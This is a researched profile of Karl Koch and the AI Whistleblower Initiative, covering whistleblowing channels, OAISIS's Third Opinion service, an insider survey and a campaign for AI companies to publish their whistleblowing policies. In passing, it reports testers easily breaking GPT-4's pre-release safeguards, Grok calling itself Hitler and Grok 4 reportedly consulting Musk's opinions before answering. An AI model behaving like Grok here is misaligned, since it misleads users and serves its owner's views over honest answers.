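# Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative: career and work

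## Who is Karl Koch, and what did he do before founding the organisation?

Karl Koch is the founder and managing director of the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit project in Berlin that helps people inside frontier AI companies raise concerns about what they see at work. These companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general models. AIWI began in early 2024 as OAISIS. Whistleblower Netzwerk e.V., a long-established association that supports whistleblowers, hosts the project. Koch leads AIWI with Maximilian Nebl, the co-founder in charge of technology and security. According to AIWI's *Supporting frontier AI employees to raise concerns*, the project does research and policy work, connects employees with vetted lawyers and helps them find funding. Koch is a different person from the West German hacker Karl Koch, who died in 1989.

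Most of what is known about Koch's earlier life comes from Koch himself. He described parts of it in CEMS's *Karl Koch*, an alumni profile by the business-school network where he studied. He described other parts to the podcast host Nathan Labenz in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an interview from August 2025. AIWI's *Karl Koch*, his staff profile, adds a few details. The three agree on the outline, but this is limited support because the information in each comes from Koch or his organisation. Tech Policy Press' *Karl Koch*, a contributor's note on an outside site, covers only his current post.

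### Whistleblowing and its three channels

Koch uses the word "whistleblowing" more broadly than most people do. He told Labenz that it means an insider raising a concern or known misconduct so that somebody will put it right, probably by going over the heads of middle management or against whoever holds power. By this definition, a whistleblower need not go to the press. Koch said that many people associate the word with Edward Snowden, the contractor who gave journalists secret US National Security Agency documents in 2013, and that this picture leaves out most of what whistleblowers do.

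He distinguished three channels:

- Internal: the insider raises the concern within the company, through a formal procedure or simply by talking to someone more senior.
- External: the insider takes it to a regulator.
- Public: the insider tells the press or the public at large, perhaps because the other channels have led nowhere, or because a regulator might make the problem worse or collude with the company.

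Most cases start inside the company. Koch cited figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. As he recalled them, more than 70 percent of the people who reported to the SEC had first spoken up internally. These cases come from finance. The figures also leave out everyone who raised a concern internally and then stopped, so the true share of concerns that begin inside a company is probably higher.

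Many people enter this channel without noticing. An engineer raises a worry with a manager who does not share it, then goes one level up. Earlier AI whistleblowers told Koch's team that they often did not think of themselves as whistleblowers at this point, because it felt like ordinary work. The manager may see it differently and may give the engineer a worse performance review. That would already be retaliation, which means punishing someone for raising a concern and can go as far as dismissal.

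Labenz suggested thinking of the channels as a ladder, with personal risk rising at each rung. Koch agreed that most insiders see it that way, but he distinguished that perception from what the law allows. The European Union's whistleblowing directive gives fairly strong protection to internal reports. It also lets people go public if they have reasonable cause to believe that someone is breaking a law the directive covers and the regulator has failed to respond in time. If they suspect collusion, they can go public straight away. Koch considered US law a patchwork, with weaker protection even for internal reports and almost none for going public. At the time of the interview, no American law specifically protected AI whistleblowers, and Koch expected the EU directive to cover violations of the EU's AI Act only from August 2026.

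Labenz had faced a similar situation in late 2022, when he had early access to GPT-4 as an OpenAI customer and asked to join the "red team", the testers who attack a model to find its faults. OpenAI gave the testers a version that it expected to refuse harmful requests, but they found it trivially easy to break. Labenz asked his contacts at the company how worried he should be, and they gave him no answers. He talked to friends in AI safety, considered going to the press, and eventually took his concerns to a member of OpenAI's board. He did not think of going to a regulator at first, and he doubted that he would have done it anyway.

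OpenAI removed Labenz from the programme soon afterwards, saying he had spoken to people outside the company. Labenz left open whether this was retaliation. Koch thought that removing a tester who cared enough to raise concerns was a strange sign about the company's culture. Under Koch's own scheme, Labenz had taken the mildest of the three routes by going to the board, which is part of the company. OpenAI objected to the informal advice he got from friends, which doesn't fit neatly into any of the three routes.

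### A management student with an interest in AI risk

CEMS is an alliance of business schools that runs a joint master's programme in international management. Koch studied at two of its members, the Rotterdam School of Management and the Stockholm School of Economics. In the interview with CEMS, he says the programme left him free to follow his own interests and that he would not be in AI safety today without it. He does not say when he began or finished the programme.

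Koch remembers doing volunteer research for the Future of Humanity Institute in the Rotterdam library in late 2016, the only firm date from this period. The institute was a research centre at the University of Oxford, directed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that studied large-scale risks to humanity. It no longer exists. On 16 April 2024, a landing page and a four-paragraph statement replaced its website (Ough, 2025, *The Misfit Prodigy*). By then, Koch had already started on OAISIS.

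He researched whether people had ever managed to speed up a technology that makes the world safer relative to one that creates risk. Changing the relative pace of technologies in this way is the central idea of differential technological development, a term Bostrom introduced in 2002. Wikipedia's *Differential technological development* (2006) defines it as a strategy for reducing the risks of new technologies by influencing the order in which they arrive. Societies would try to delay harmful technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the harmful ones.

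Suppose, for example, that cheap tools for designing a dangerous virus will exist in ten years, and that a method for producing a vaccine against any new virus within weeks will take fifteen. For five years, somebody could start an outbreak that nobody could quickly stop. If a government funds the vaccine method now and brings it forward to year nine, that gap never opens, even though the design tools are not banned and still arrive in year ten. If the government instead spread the same money over all of biology, it might bring both dates forward by two years and leave the gap just as long. The strategy is called "differential" because the difference between the two dates is what matters.

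The strategy depends on people being able to tell years ahead which technologies will protect and which will harm, and then to advance one kind without advancing the other. Both assumptions may be wrong. Laboratory methods that help to make vaccines, for example, can also help to make viruses. A company or country that fears falling behind its competitors also has a reason to delay protective work and rush the rest. A good historical precedent would be evidence that people can overcome these obstacles. The CEMS profile gives Koch's question but not the answer he reached.

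Koch was most interested in competition between AI developers. He told The Cognitive Revolution that in the 2010s he already saw this arms race as a kind of "root evil" behind many other problems, such as developers skipping safety work. He still had this concern after the volunteer research, and it came up again when he started to think about whistleblowing.

Koch also wrote what he calls a first publication on the topic, at the home of a friend from CEMS. He says it eventually got him a place at an AI safety research camp after he graduated. He mentions no title, journal or year, so it is hard to say how substantial it was.

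He does not name the camp or describe his project there. The best-known series under that description is the AI Safety Camp, which held its first edition in Gran Canaria in April 2018 and planned its second for Prague that October. If Koch went to one of these, he went in April 2018 at the earliest. Linsefors, whose search for fellow researchers had started the project, and a co-author wrote that the organisers of the first edition received 32 applications, interviewed the applicants and accepted 25, four of whom could not come. Participants formed teams around research ideas, prepared online for about six weeks and then worked together in person for ten days, without teachers. The organisers wanted people who already took AI risk seriously and needed practice in research, but did not require everyone to have research experience. Of the four subject areas, policy and strategy would have best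 suited Koch, a management graduate with a question about the history of technology.

During his studies, Koch heard a talk in Stockholm by a fellow of the Future of Humanity Institute. Through a friend from CEMS, he met a person he does not name, who stayed in AI safety and later helped him launch AIWI. Friends in Rotterdam gave him *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark's 2017 book about the future of AI, for his birthday. Koch admired Tegmark and says he has since had the "still somewhat surreal" pleasure of working with him.

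### Consulting, a software company and the reasons for waiting

At least two participants in the Gran Canaria camp shifted their career plans towards AI safety. Koch, however, told Labenz that he dropped out of the scene for a bit after his camp.

Koch had wanted to be a consultant. He did an internship at Bain, a large international management consultancy, but was not offered a permanent job. When CEMS asked him for a failure that had taught him something, he chose this one. He said he had wanted the internship a lot and came to see that it was not a fit for him. The profile gives no date for the internship, so it is unclear how it relates to his job as a management consultant in Hong Kong, which he held for a few years.

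He then started a business that sold software as a service, meaning programs that customers use over the internet, usually for a subscription. According to AIWI, a buyer acquired the business in 2023. The staff profile does not name the consultancy, the software company or the buyer, and it gives no price or number of employees or customers. The sale therefore shows that another party was willing to take over the business, but little about how large or successful it was. If his camp was in 2018 or later, Koch spent about five years at most on the consulting and the company combined.

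Koch gives two reasons for not going into AI safety straight away. The first is his timelines, the field's term for estimates of how long it will take to develop very advanced AI. He told The Cognitive Revolution that his were "very different" then, though he gives no figure, and he noted in the CEMS profile that in 2016 people commonly expected today's pace of progress to come later. Someone who thinks the critical years are decades away loses much less by spending five years elsewhere than someone who thinks they are close.

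Koch's second reason was that he first wanted to learn how to solve problems with other people and build an organisation from scratch, which he could do in consulting and at a company of his own. In 2016 much of the work on AI risk was research, done at places like the Future of Humanity Institute, and there was less for a manager to do. Koch believed that a management education would become useful "once things moved from theory to practice". He thinks the field has since moved that way, and he tells other CEMS graduates that it is very short of people with managerial skills.

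Koch gave both reasons in hindsight, after he had returned to the field and found the skills useful. They may well be accurate, but the Bain internship suggests that consulting also attracted him for its own sake. He told CEMS that without the programme he would probably have gone straight into consulting or a startup, and he went on to do both anyway. His student years also gave him some knowledge of the field and a few contacts in it.

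He began calling them after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Koch says the "alarm bells went off" for him by then at the latest, because AI was moving much faster than most people had anticipated in the late 2010s. By mid-2023 he was discussing with AI governance researchers what someone with his background could usefully build.

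## How and why did he found OAISIS, and how did it become AIWI?

Koch told The Cognitive Revolution that transparency soon stood out in his talks with governance researchers, because the world would need more of it however AI developed. He considered whistleblowing and tracing computing power as two ways to increase it.

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, so an outsider who knows where the chips are and how heavily they are used can estimate who is training a large model. Other people have since taken up this kind of monitoring. Koch chose whistleblowing, which he recalls had come up in writing about AI since 2017 or 2018. Chip records can show that a company is training a large model, but employees also know whether it was tested properly and what the tests found, which the records can't show.

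Koch also had personal reasons. He told CEMS that he really wants to know what is happening inside AI companies and cares about supporting people who do the right thing. Starting a non-profit cost him income, and he noted that a career in whistleblowing may put off future employers, but he says the choice was not difficult.

### The arms-race argument

Koch's original case for whistleblowing came from his old worry about competition between AI developers. He described the companies as players in a game of many rounds who would like to trust each other's statements about how fast and how carefully they are moving. Without transparency, they cannot tell whether the others keep their promises, so they have little basis for cooperating.

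Suppose companies A and B each promise to test every new model for three months before releasing it. If both keep the promise, each company gets 3 points per release. If B secretly skips the tests, it reaches customers first and gets 5 points, while A gets 0. If both skip the tests, neither gains a lead and both run a higher risk of an accident, so each gets 1 point.

With only one release, each company would skip the tests, because skipping earns more points whatever the other does. With many releases, A can test for as long as B does and stop for good once it learns that B has cheated. Over ten releases, B then earns 30 points by keeping the promise. If B cheats and A finds out after the first release, B earns 5 points once and 1 point nine times, or 14 in total.

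This works only if A finds out. If A never does, B gets 50 points by cheating every time. A can work this out too, so it has no reason to believe B's promise or to keep its own. Both companies then skip the tests and get 10 points each, although both would have preferred 30.

An insider at B who reveals the missing tests can solve this problem. In the example, B gains from cheating only if it can keep the cheating hidden for more than five of the ten releases. Insiders therefore don't have to reveal every breach, as long as B expects one of them to speak up fairly early.

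The argument has weak points. A's threat to stop testing matters to B only while B expects more releases. If B believes its next model will give it a permanent lead, it no longer cares what A does afterwards, so it again has an incentive to cheat.

A also has to hear about the missing tests. If an insider raises the concern only inside B, as most do at first, A will normally never learn of it. The internal report may still lead B to run the tests. But for companies to check each other's promises, some insiders will have to take the greater risk of going to the public or to a regulator that acts on what it learns.

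*INSIDE AI #16* (2025), an issue of the AI Whistleblower Initiative's newsletter, summarised a report on how to verify international AI agreements. According to the report, whistleblower programmes might make reliable verification possible if key people can report from a safe and neutral place. The report also warned that the party under inspection can hide violations, intimidate potential whistleblowers or pick loyal staff, which makes the method less useful in areas such as national security.

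Koch gave Labenz another reason for whistleblowing that does not depend on a race. Rules and tests cover dangers that somebody anticipated, whereas insiders can report whatever they come across. He was especially interested in internal deployment, a company's own use of a model, often before release. Outside testers could not observe this in August 2025. Koch said he knew of at least one frontier company whose monitoring had been broken for three to four weeks after a major release. He did not name the company or say how he knew, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

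### From the first ideas to a working project

In mid-2023 none of this seemed urgent, and Koch thought he might be too early. OpenAI had just set up its "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and had promised it a share of the company's computing power.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days. Koch saw this as the first sign that things might not be going well even in companies that presented themselves as responsible, and he decided to speed up. The research phase properly began in early 2024.

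Two cases at OpenAI then drew much more attention to the subject. The first involved Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who lost his job there in 2024. As Koch understands it, OpenAI penalised him for sharing information and for taking concerns to the board, among other things. Labenz says outright that the company fired Aschenbrenner for going over his managers' heads to the board with security concerns. OpenAI has denied that those concerns led to his departure.

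The second case concerned OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements, which are promises not to criticise the company. According to The Information, until May 2024 OpenAI required departing employees to sign one if they wanted to keep equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over how the company was handling AI development, was willing to give up his shares to speak freely. Whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate, and OpenAI has since removed the policy.

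In June 2024 Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI engineer William Saunders and other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies not to forbid criticism about risks and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They also asked companies to support a culture of open criticism and not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed. One signatory, Neel Nanda, still works at Google DeepMind, where he leads a research team, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative.

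Koch's project was already under way when the letter appeared, but the letter helped shape how others saw it. *Rechenschaftsbericht und Jahresabschluss 2024*, the annual report of the host association Whistleblower-Netzwerk, presents OAISIS as a way to support people like the signatories. It credits the initiative to experts from the start-up scene, a description that fits Koch and Nebl.

Koch spent much of 2024 talking to governance researchers and insiders. In the podcast interview he first says the team spoke to "well over 100" of them. When Labenz later mentions a hundred insiders, Koch corrects him and says it was 170 governance researchers and some insiders. Most of these people therefore did not work at the companies Koch wanted to understand, and he does not say how many did.

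OAISIS launched its first service, Third Opinion, on 12 December 2024. Koch says the team developed it with one of the OpenAI whistleblowers, whom he does not name.

### Labenz's two objections

Labenz asked Koch why a leaked secret should change anything when public scandals do not. His example was xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its chatbot Grok 3 had called itself Hitler, and the company then presented Grok 4 in a livestream without mentioning the episode. Reports soon followed that Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before answering questions.

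Koch called this a tough question. He said that disclosures differ enormously in scale, and that most people had probably already made up their minds about xAI. The same behaviour in ChatGPT, he said, would have been a bigger story because it would have been a bigger change. He also thought it was better to know, since companies that expect exposure have a reason to behave. He agreed that society needs other safeguards besides whistleblowers.

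The non-disparagement case gives Koch some support, because OpenAI dropped the policy once people knew about it. But changing a contract costs a company little compared with delaying a profitable model, and Koch named no disclosure about AI that had led to anything like that. Labenz suspected that the messenger also matters. He thought people took Kokotajlo seriously because he had quietly risked his own money, while they could dismiss Aschenbrenner as promoting his next venture.

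The objection weakens the arms-race argument less. In the two-company example, A can respond once it learns that B is cheating, even if the public doesn't care.

Labenz's other worry was that whistleblowing might make companies more secretive. Managers who fear disclosures might tell fewer people what is going on, leaving fewer people able to raise an alarm. Koch estimated that only a few thousand people worldwide are in a position to notice the gravest problems. Labenz thought, however, that commercial motives explain most of the secrecy and that a support organisation would add little to it.

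Koch admitted that a secretive culture is hard to reverse. He had heard, though only as hearsay, that OpenAI was caught in a cycle: employees who could not find out what was happening leaked to the press, and the company restricted information further. He saw three ways to push back:

- The law can require companies to disclose information, as the EU's AI Act does.
- Legal protection for people who go to a regulator gives companies a reason to improve their internal channels, because otherwise employees will take their concerns elsewhere. Koch cited a Transparency International study of more than 70 companies, which he thought came from its Dutch branch. It found large improvements in internal systems between 2019 and 2024, a period in which the EU's whistleblowing directive came into force.
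- Secrecy harms the company's own work, since researchers need to know the context of a problem to solve it.

The study is relevant, but it measured how companies handle reports, not how much they tell their staff. A company could improve its reporting system while telling its staff less. Koch's point about research is stronger for technical knowledge than for what a whistleblower might reveal, because an engineer can improve a model without knowing that managers ignored a safety warning about it.

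### Partners, host and money

Koch's co-founder, Maximilian Nebl, is a programmer who led engineering and quality-assurance teams at financial technology companies and was chief technology officer in logistics technology, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's profile of him. His work on security is central to the organisation because its users may lose their careers if they are identified.

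Sources differ on whether Koch is the founder or a co-founder. The launch press release, OAISIS's *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024), calls Koch and Nebl co-founders. In a July 2025 press release, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025) calls Koch "founder", and its staff page lists him as founder and Nebl as co-founder. The Cognitive Revolution uses both words for Koch on the same page. Koch and Nebl set up the project together and Koch runs it, so "founder" probably reflects his position as its head and public face, though nobody involved has publicly explained the difference.

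Kosmas Zittel, managing director of AIWI's host association, Whistleblower-Netzwerk, is AIWI's partner there and contributes his experience and contacts. The association dates from 2006 and had 100 members in June 2024. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Whistleblower-Netzwerk e.V*, it gives free legal advice and psychological support. One of its board members, Martin Porwoll, was commercial director of a pharmacy in Bottrop when he discovered in 2016 that it was underdosing cancer drugs. His boss was sentenced to twelve years in prison, and Porwoll lost his job. The association gave Koch and Nebl, who came from technology start-ups, access to people with first-hand experience of whistleblowing.

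Labenz, the interviewer, is also a supporter, and said in the podcast that he had made modest donations, helped with fundraising and done some volunteer work. He raised serious objections with Koch, but the interview is not an outsider's assessment.

OAISIS began with almost no money of its own. The host's accounts list no income or spending for the project in 2024, and its bank account held €1.94 at the end of that year. The founders may have worked unpaid or covered the costs themselves.

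That changed in 2025, as Whistleblower-Netzwerk's *Jahrestätigkeitsbericht 2025* shows:

| AIWI in 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Grant from the National Philanthropic Trust | €224,405 |
| Donations for the project | €40,781 |
| Spending on staff | €62,514 |
| Other spending | €97,468 |
| Left in reserve at the end of the year | €105,554 |

The project hired two employees. It also brought in more than 70 percent of the host association's total income that year, so the association now depends heavily on the project.

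The grant came from a donor-advised fund. A donor pays into such a fund and recommends who should receive the money, but the recipient's accounts show only the organisation that manages the fund. The German parliament's lobbying register (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026) confirms that the money was for AIWI and also names no individual donor.

One likely source is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds much AI safety work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists a recommended grant of $251,000 from Tallinn to OAISIS, payable to Whistleblower-Netzwerk. At 2025 exchange rates this is close to the sum from the National Philanthropic Trust, but no document shows that it is the same money. Labenz was one of the twelve people who evaluated applications in that round. The fund does not disclose how each evaluator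 voted or whether Labenz took part in the decision on OAISIS.

### The new name

OAISIS became the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) in July 2025. The newsletter announced the change earlier that month, and on 25 July the organisation posted on Bluesky that "OAISIS is now AIWI". It said the new name strengthened its commitment to whistleblowers and insiders, and that its work and values would stay the same. The name change explains why The Information, writing in 2026, dated the founding to only a year earlier.

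The launch press release and the host's annual reports use "OAISIS" without spelling it out. The name looks like "oasis" with "AI" inside it, which would suit a refuge, but this is a guess.

The new name describes what the organisation does, which the old one did not. It also uses the word "whistleblower", although Koch's team had learned that the people it addresses often do not see themselves that way. The December 2024 press release had avoided the word and referred to "AI professionals" with concerns. Five days after the change, Koch was on Capitol Hill for National Whistleblower Day, asking AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies.

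## What has he built for insiders, and what has he asked of AI companies?

Third Opinion lets insiders ask outside experts about a concern without revealing who they are or where they work. Insiders had repeatedly told Koch's team that they had seen something troubling at work but could not tell whether it was serious. If they asked a friend, an expert or a journalist, they risked giving away confidential information. With Third Opinion, Koch's team passes the question to an expert and the answer back to the insider.

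### How Third Opinion works

AIWI's *Third Opinion* describes the process:

1. The insider writes a question that contains no confidential information and does not point to a person or company.
2. The insider submits it through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. The team does not ask for an email address, so the insider has to log back in to look for a reply.
3. The insider and the team refine the question, usually on an anonymous call with the camera off.
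4. They choose experts together. The experts must be independent of the insider's company, and they see the question only after agreeing to keep it confidential.
5. The team passes on the answers and any follow-up questions. This can take several weeks.
6. If the insider is still worried, the team can refer them to a support organisation or a lawyer.

The insider can tell the lawyer confidential details because legal privilege protects what clients tell their lawyers. Koch told The Cognitive Revolution that many insiders doubt a lawyer would understand a technical problem. The experts from the earlier steps can therefore help the lawyer where the law allows it.

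AIWI illustrates the service with an invented employee, Tom, who works at "Omega AI Labs". Omega tests what its models can do but does not publish these evaluations. Tom suspects that a company of this size should publish them, but he may be overreacting, and he does not want outsiders to learn what Omega does.

Tom first asks, "Should my lab publish their model evals?" An expert who knows nothing about the lab could give only a general opinion, and might infer from "my lab" that Tom's lab doesn't publish them. On a call, Tom and the team rewrite the question to ask what should determine whether a lab publishes its evaluations, when it should or shouldn't, and what leading labs have published so far. Tom suggests two researchers and the team adds a third.

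Suppose the researchers answer that a lab should publish its results unless they would help someone misuse the model. Tom knows whether Omega's results would do that, so he can apply the answer himself without telling the researchers about Omega. In AIWI's version, he uses their advice to persuade his team to change its policy and never has to make a disclosure.

Tom's case is easy because many labs face the same choice. But if only five people have seen a model behave strangely, a question precise enough to get a useful answer may point to those five. AIWI tells insiders to imagine a knowledgeable colleague reading the question, and to be as specific as they can without revealing to that colleague who is asking, which may leave very little to ask about some of the most serious concerns.

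The team also says it cannot guarantee anonymity, since much of the risk comes from the insider's own computer. It deletes conversations after 21 days without activity, but a court could order it to hand over anything it still holds.

### Would it have helped Labenz?

Labenz told Koch that if Third Opinion had existed in late 2022, he would have used it instead of taking the informal advice that led to him losing his place in OpenAI's GPT-4 testing.

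He had been one of about two dozen testers of GPT-4 and had worked on it intensively for two months. He worried that it was much more capable than the previous model, while OpenAI seemed to have made little progress in controlling it, though he did not think it could do irreversible damage. His contacts would not say whether the company had a launch date or a safety standard to meet first.

One of Labenz's friends suggested going to OpenAI's board. The board member he reached was confident they could get access to GPT-4 if they wanted it, which did not reassure him. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had begun to work with Labenz. OpenAI told him after his dismissal that it would consider whom METR worked with when deciding whether to renew METR's access, which he took as a threat.

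Labenz thinks a confidential service would have given him the outside view he needed without giving OpenAI its stated reason for removing him. He said he might still be on good terms with the company, though it might have dismissed him anyway for going over his contacts' heads. He also found the three months a strain. He caught himself imagining going public and becoming a hero, and he thinks he could easily have made a worse decision under slightly more pressure.

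The service would probably have helped with the strain, but his question would have been hard to disguise because OpenAI had not announced GPT-4 and only a few people were testing it.

The experts could have told Labenz whether poor safeguards so close to a launch would be alarming, but not whether OpenAI had better ones it was keeping from him. A couple of weeks after his dismissal, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Labenz saw that it had better controls than the testers had been shown. The company was also releasing a weaker model first to find problems. He now says that OpenAI's refusal to answer gave him a much worse impression than the facts justified.

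Little is public about how much insiders use Third Opinion. AIWI's page on the service doesn't state how many questions it has received, and Koch didn't say in the interview. He said the team had supplied specially secured devices to people at risk, but not how many, or whether those people had come through Third Opinion.

Low use would not prove that the service had failed. Koch guessed that perhaps dozens of people would ever face the most serious decisions, and Labenz pointed out that nobody would call if everything went well. But without any usage figures, outsiders cannot tell whether few people need the service or few know about it and trust it.

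### The survey of insiders

Koch's team also surveyed insiders. It sent links through its network and directly to people it knew of, with a separate link for each AI company, and later added a public call for responses. It collected no names or contact details. The survey was still open in August 2025, when Koch gave Labenz these results:

- About half of the respondents had little confidence in their ability to judge risks.
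- None was confident that the government would understand a report or act on it.
- Over 90 percent could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers.
- 55 percent worked at companies that say they have a whistleblowing policy, but did not know that it existed or where to find it.
- All of them wanted companies to publish their policies.

Koch did not say how many people answered the survey, and AIWI's campaign page quotes it without giving a number. The results would fit a survey of eleven people as well as one of a thousand, since six out of eleven rounds to 55 percent and ten out of eleven is over 90 percent.

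Even unanimous support in a small sample is weak evidence of what all insiders think. If 20 insiders picked at random all favoured publication, up to 14 percent of all insiders could still oppose it, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With 100 insiders, the figure would be about 3 percent.

Many of Koch's respondents came through his network, and all of them chose to answer questions about whistleblowing. They probably care more about the subject than their colleagues do, so the survey is likely to overstate support for publication. It may also overstate awareness of company policies, because people who care about whistleblowing should be more likely to know their company's policy. But insiders who had looked for help and found none may also have been especially keen to answer. Because the survey was anonymous, the team could not easily check that everyone who answered the public call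 worked at an AI company.

The survey is better evidence that a problem exists than of how common it is. One respondent wrote that asking about the company's procedures felt uncomfortable. A former insider told AIWI that managers would automatically find out if an employee took training on internal whistleblowing. Some employees will not look for the policy if doing so can attract attention, but they could read a public one at home without anyone knowing.

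### Publish Your Policies

AIWI launched its campaign on 30 July 2025 at the National Whistleblower Day event in Washington. It asks companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, which set out what people can report, who investigates, and how the company protects those who speak up. AIWI's *AI Companies*, the campaign page, distinguishes three levels of openness:

- Level 0: the company says that it has a policy, promises not to retaliate or gives a contact address.
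- Level 1: the company publishes the policy itself, so that outsiders can judge it.
- Level 2: the company also publishes evidence of how well the system works, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and complaints of retaliation.

AIWI considers Level 1 the minimum. It looked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral. All six had reached Level 0, but only OpenAI had reached Level 1, and none had reached Level 2. The other five had therefore published no full policy that an outsider could assess.

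A rise in reports in the Level 2 figures can reflect growing trust in the company rather than growing misconduct. Suppose a company receives 40 reports in one year, 30 of them anonymous, and 60 the next year, 20 of them anonymous. The anonymous share has fallen from 75 to 33 percent, which suggests that more employees trust the company enough to give their names. Koch said he would hope to see this trend.

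According to AIWI's launch press release, *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies* (2025), over 30 organisations and experts supported the campaign, including Transparency International, the National Whistleblower Center, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. Kokotajlo and Labenz also signed. Koch described the coalition as the first to bring established whistleblowing organisations together with people from AI.

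Koch's main argument is that publication places essentially no burden on companies. They already have the policies, which contain procedures, not trade secrets. He expects a company that takes whistleblowing seriously to already measure how its system performs. If it has no figures to publish, he said, outsiders can learn something from that too. The campaign page lists companies in other industries that publish their policies, including the chip-equipment maker ASML and the brewer Heineken. It also cites a study of about 70 Dutch companies, 54 percent of which publish statistics on whistleblowing cases.

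The argument is convincing for posting an existing document online. But AIWI's examples of what belongs in a Level 1 policy include a clear statement that the policy gives people enforceable rights. That would be a real concession for American technology companies, which usually reserve the right to dismiss employees at any time. Level 2 could also hurt a company, because journalists and opposing lawyers could use a published count of retaliation complaints. A company with a decent policy may still have reasons to keep it private.

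xAI gave a weaker reason. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, xAI said that its policy applies only to its own employees. That doesn't explain why others shouldn't read it.

Koch admits that a company's policy can look great and still perform badly. The campaign page lists some ways this happens: managers ignore the procedure, investigators lack resources, or colleagues punish the person informally. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that in January 2026, the same month OpenAI published a better policy, it dismissed a safety executive who had objected to a product launch. OpenAI denies any connection between the objection and the dismissal.

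AIWI therefore advises insiders to see an independent lawyer before they report a serious concern, even inside the company. It cites research showing that internal whistleblowers account for over 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. Most people report internally first, so this figure doesn't show that internal reporting is many times more dangerous than external reporting. But an employer can hardly punish someone for a report it never learns about, such as a confidential one to a regulator.

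### What the companies have published

OpenAI had published its three-page whistleblowing policy in October 2024, nine months before the campaign began. AIWI reviewed it with outside specialists, including Wim Vandekerckhove, a professor of business ethics who led the work on the international standard for internal whistleblowing systems. The reviewers liked that people could report anonymously and that the policy covered contractors. They objected to the role of OpenAI's legal team, whose first duty is to protect the company. AIWI sent its findings to OpenAI's leadership and discussed them with the company.

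On 12 January 2026 OpenAI issued a revised policy of 13 pages. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), it wholly or partly met eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including three of the five that AIWI considered critical:

- The compliance team now coordinates reports, which reduces the legal team's role.
- Concerns about AI safety have their own category and review process.
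- OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. After closing a case about retaliation, discrimination or harassment, it will check back 30 to 45 days later.

The policy also seems to cover more kinds of danger. OpenAI (2024) had described AI safety reports as reports of broken laws, regulations or company policies. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) also tells staff to speak up about anything that could create a serious health or safety risk to society. This matters because an AI insider may see something dangerous that no rule yet forbids.

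The policy still has large gaps. If an employee reports a skipped safety test and the investigators find nothing wrong, the employee cannot appeal. The policy also doesn't specify whether the promise not to retaliate is legally binding beyond what the law already requires, or how OpenAI will check that the system works. The count of eight comes from AIWI's own assessment, which it called preliminary, and doesn't separate the recommendations that OpenAI met in full from those it met in part.

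Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules on the safeguards that more capable models need. An employee can use it to report, for example, that Anthropic skipped a test those rules require. Other policies, which Anthropic had not made public, cover fraud and discrimination. In *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), AIWI welcomed the company's commitment to monitor and review its whistleblowing system, a commitment no other frontier company had made publicly. Anthropic would reach Level 2 if it published the results.

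AIWI has not treated Anthropic's policy consistently. In December it counted Anthropic as the second major company to publish one, leaving four that had not. In June 2026 its campaign table still showed only OpenAI at Level 1. The table may have been out of date, or AIWI may have decided that a partial policy was not enough.

The other four companies had still not reached Level 1 in that table:

- Google DeepMind: Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune (2025) that Google had become more open about its whistleblower policy. AIWI says that some companies have published fragments, which may explain the different judgements. Koch told Labenz that Google had come last in the Dutch study, while the campaign page puts it in the bottom three.
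- Meta: the company did not answer when the news site Transformer asked whether it would publish its policy. Nor did Google's parent company, Alphabet.
- xAI: it told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had a policy, but kept it private.
- Mistral: it had disclosed that a policy existed, but not the full text.

### Did the campaign cause the changes?

AIWI's contact with OpenAI is the best evidence of its influence, but OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the assessment arrived. The timing also fits SB 53, a California law that took effect less than two weeks before the revised policy appeared. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. OpenAI's new policy refers to the law and links to the state attorney general's whistleblowing page.

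The law doesn't explain every change. AIWI found that the policy leaves out some of the law's requirements, such as monthly updates to whistleblowers. The check 30 to 45 days after a case closes is not among the requirements AIWI lists, and AIWI had criticised OpenAI for promising no follow-up. AIWI's advice may have led to this change, but OpenAI's own staff could also have thought of it. A draft from before AIWI's assessment would help settle the question, but OpenAI hasn't published one.

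AIWI called Anthropic the first company to publish its whistleblowing policy without pressure from a regulator or a scandal. That is generous, because California's governor had signed SB 53 in September 2025 and it was about to take effect. The Future of Life Institute had also been asking companies about their policies since before the campaign began. But SB 53 requires a reporting channel, not publication of the whole policy, and Google and Meta, which also operate in California, did not publish theirs. The law alone therefore can't explain Anthropic's decision, and the campaign may have contributed.

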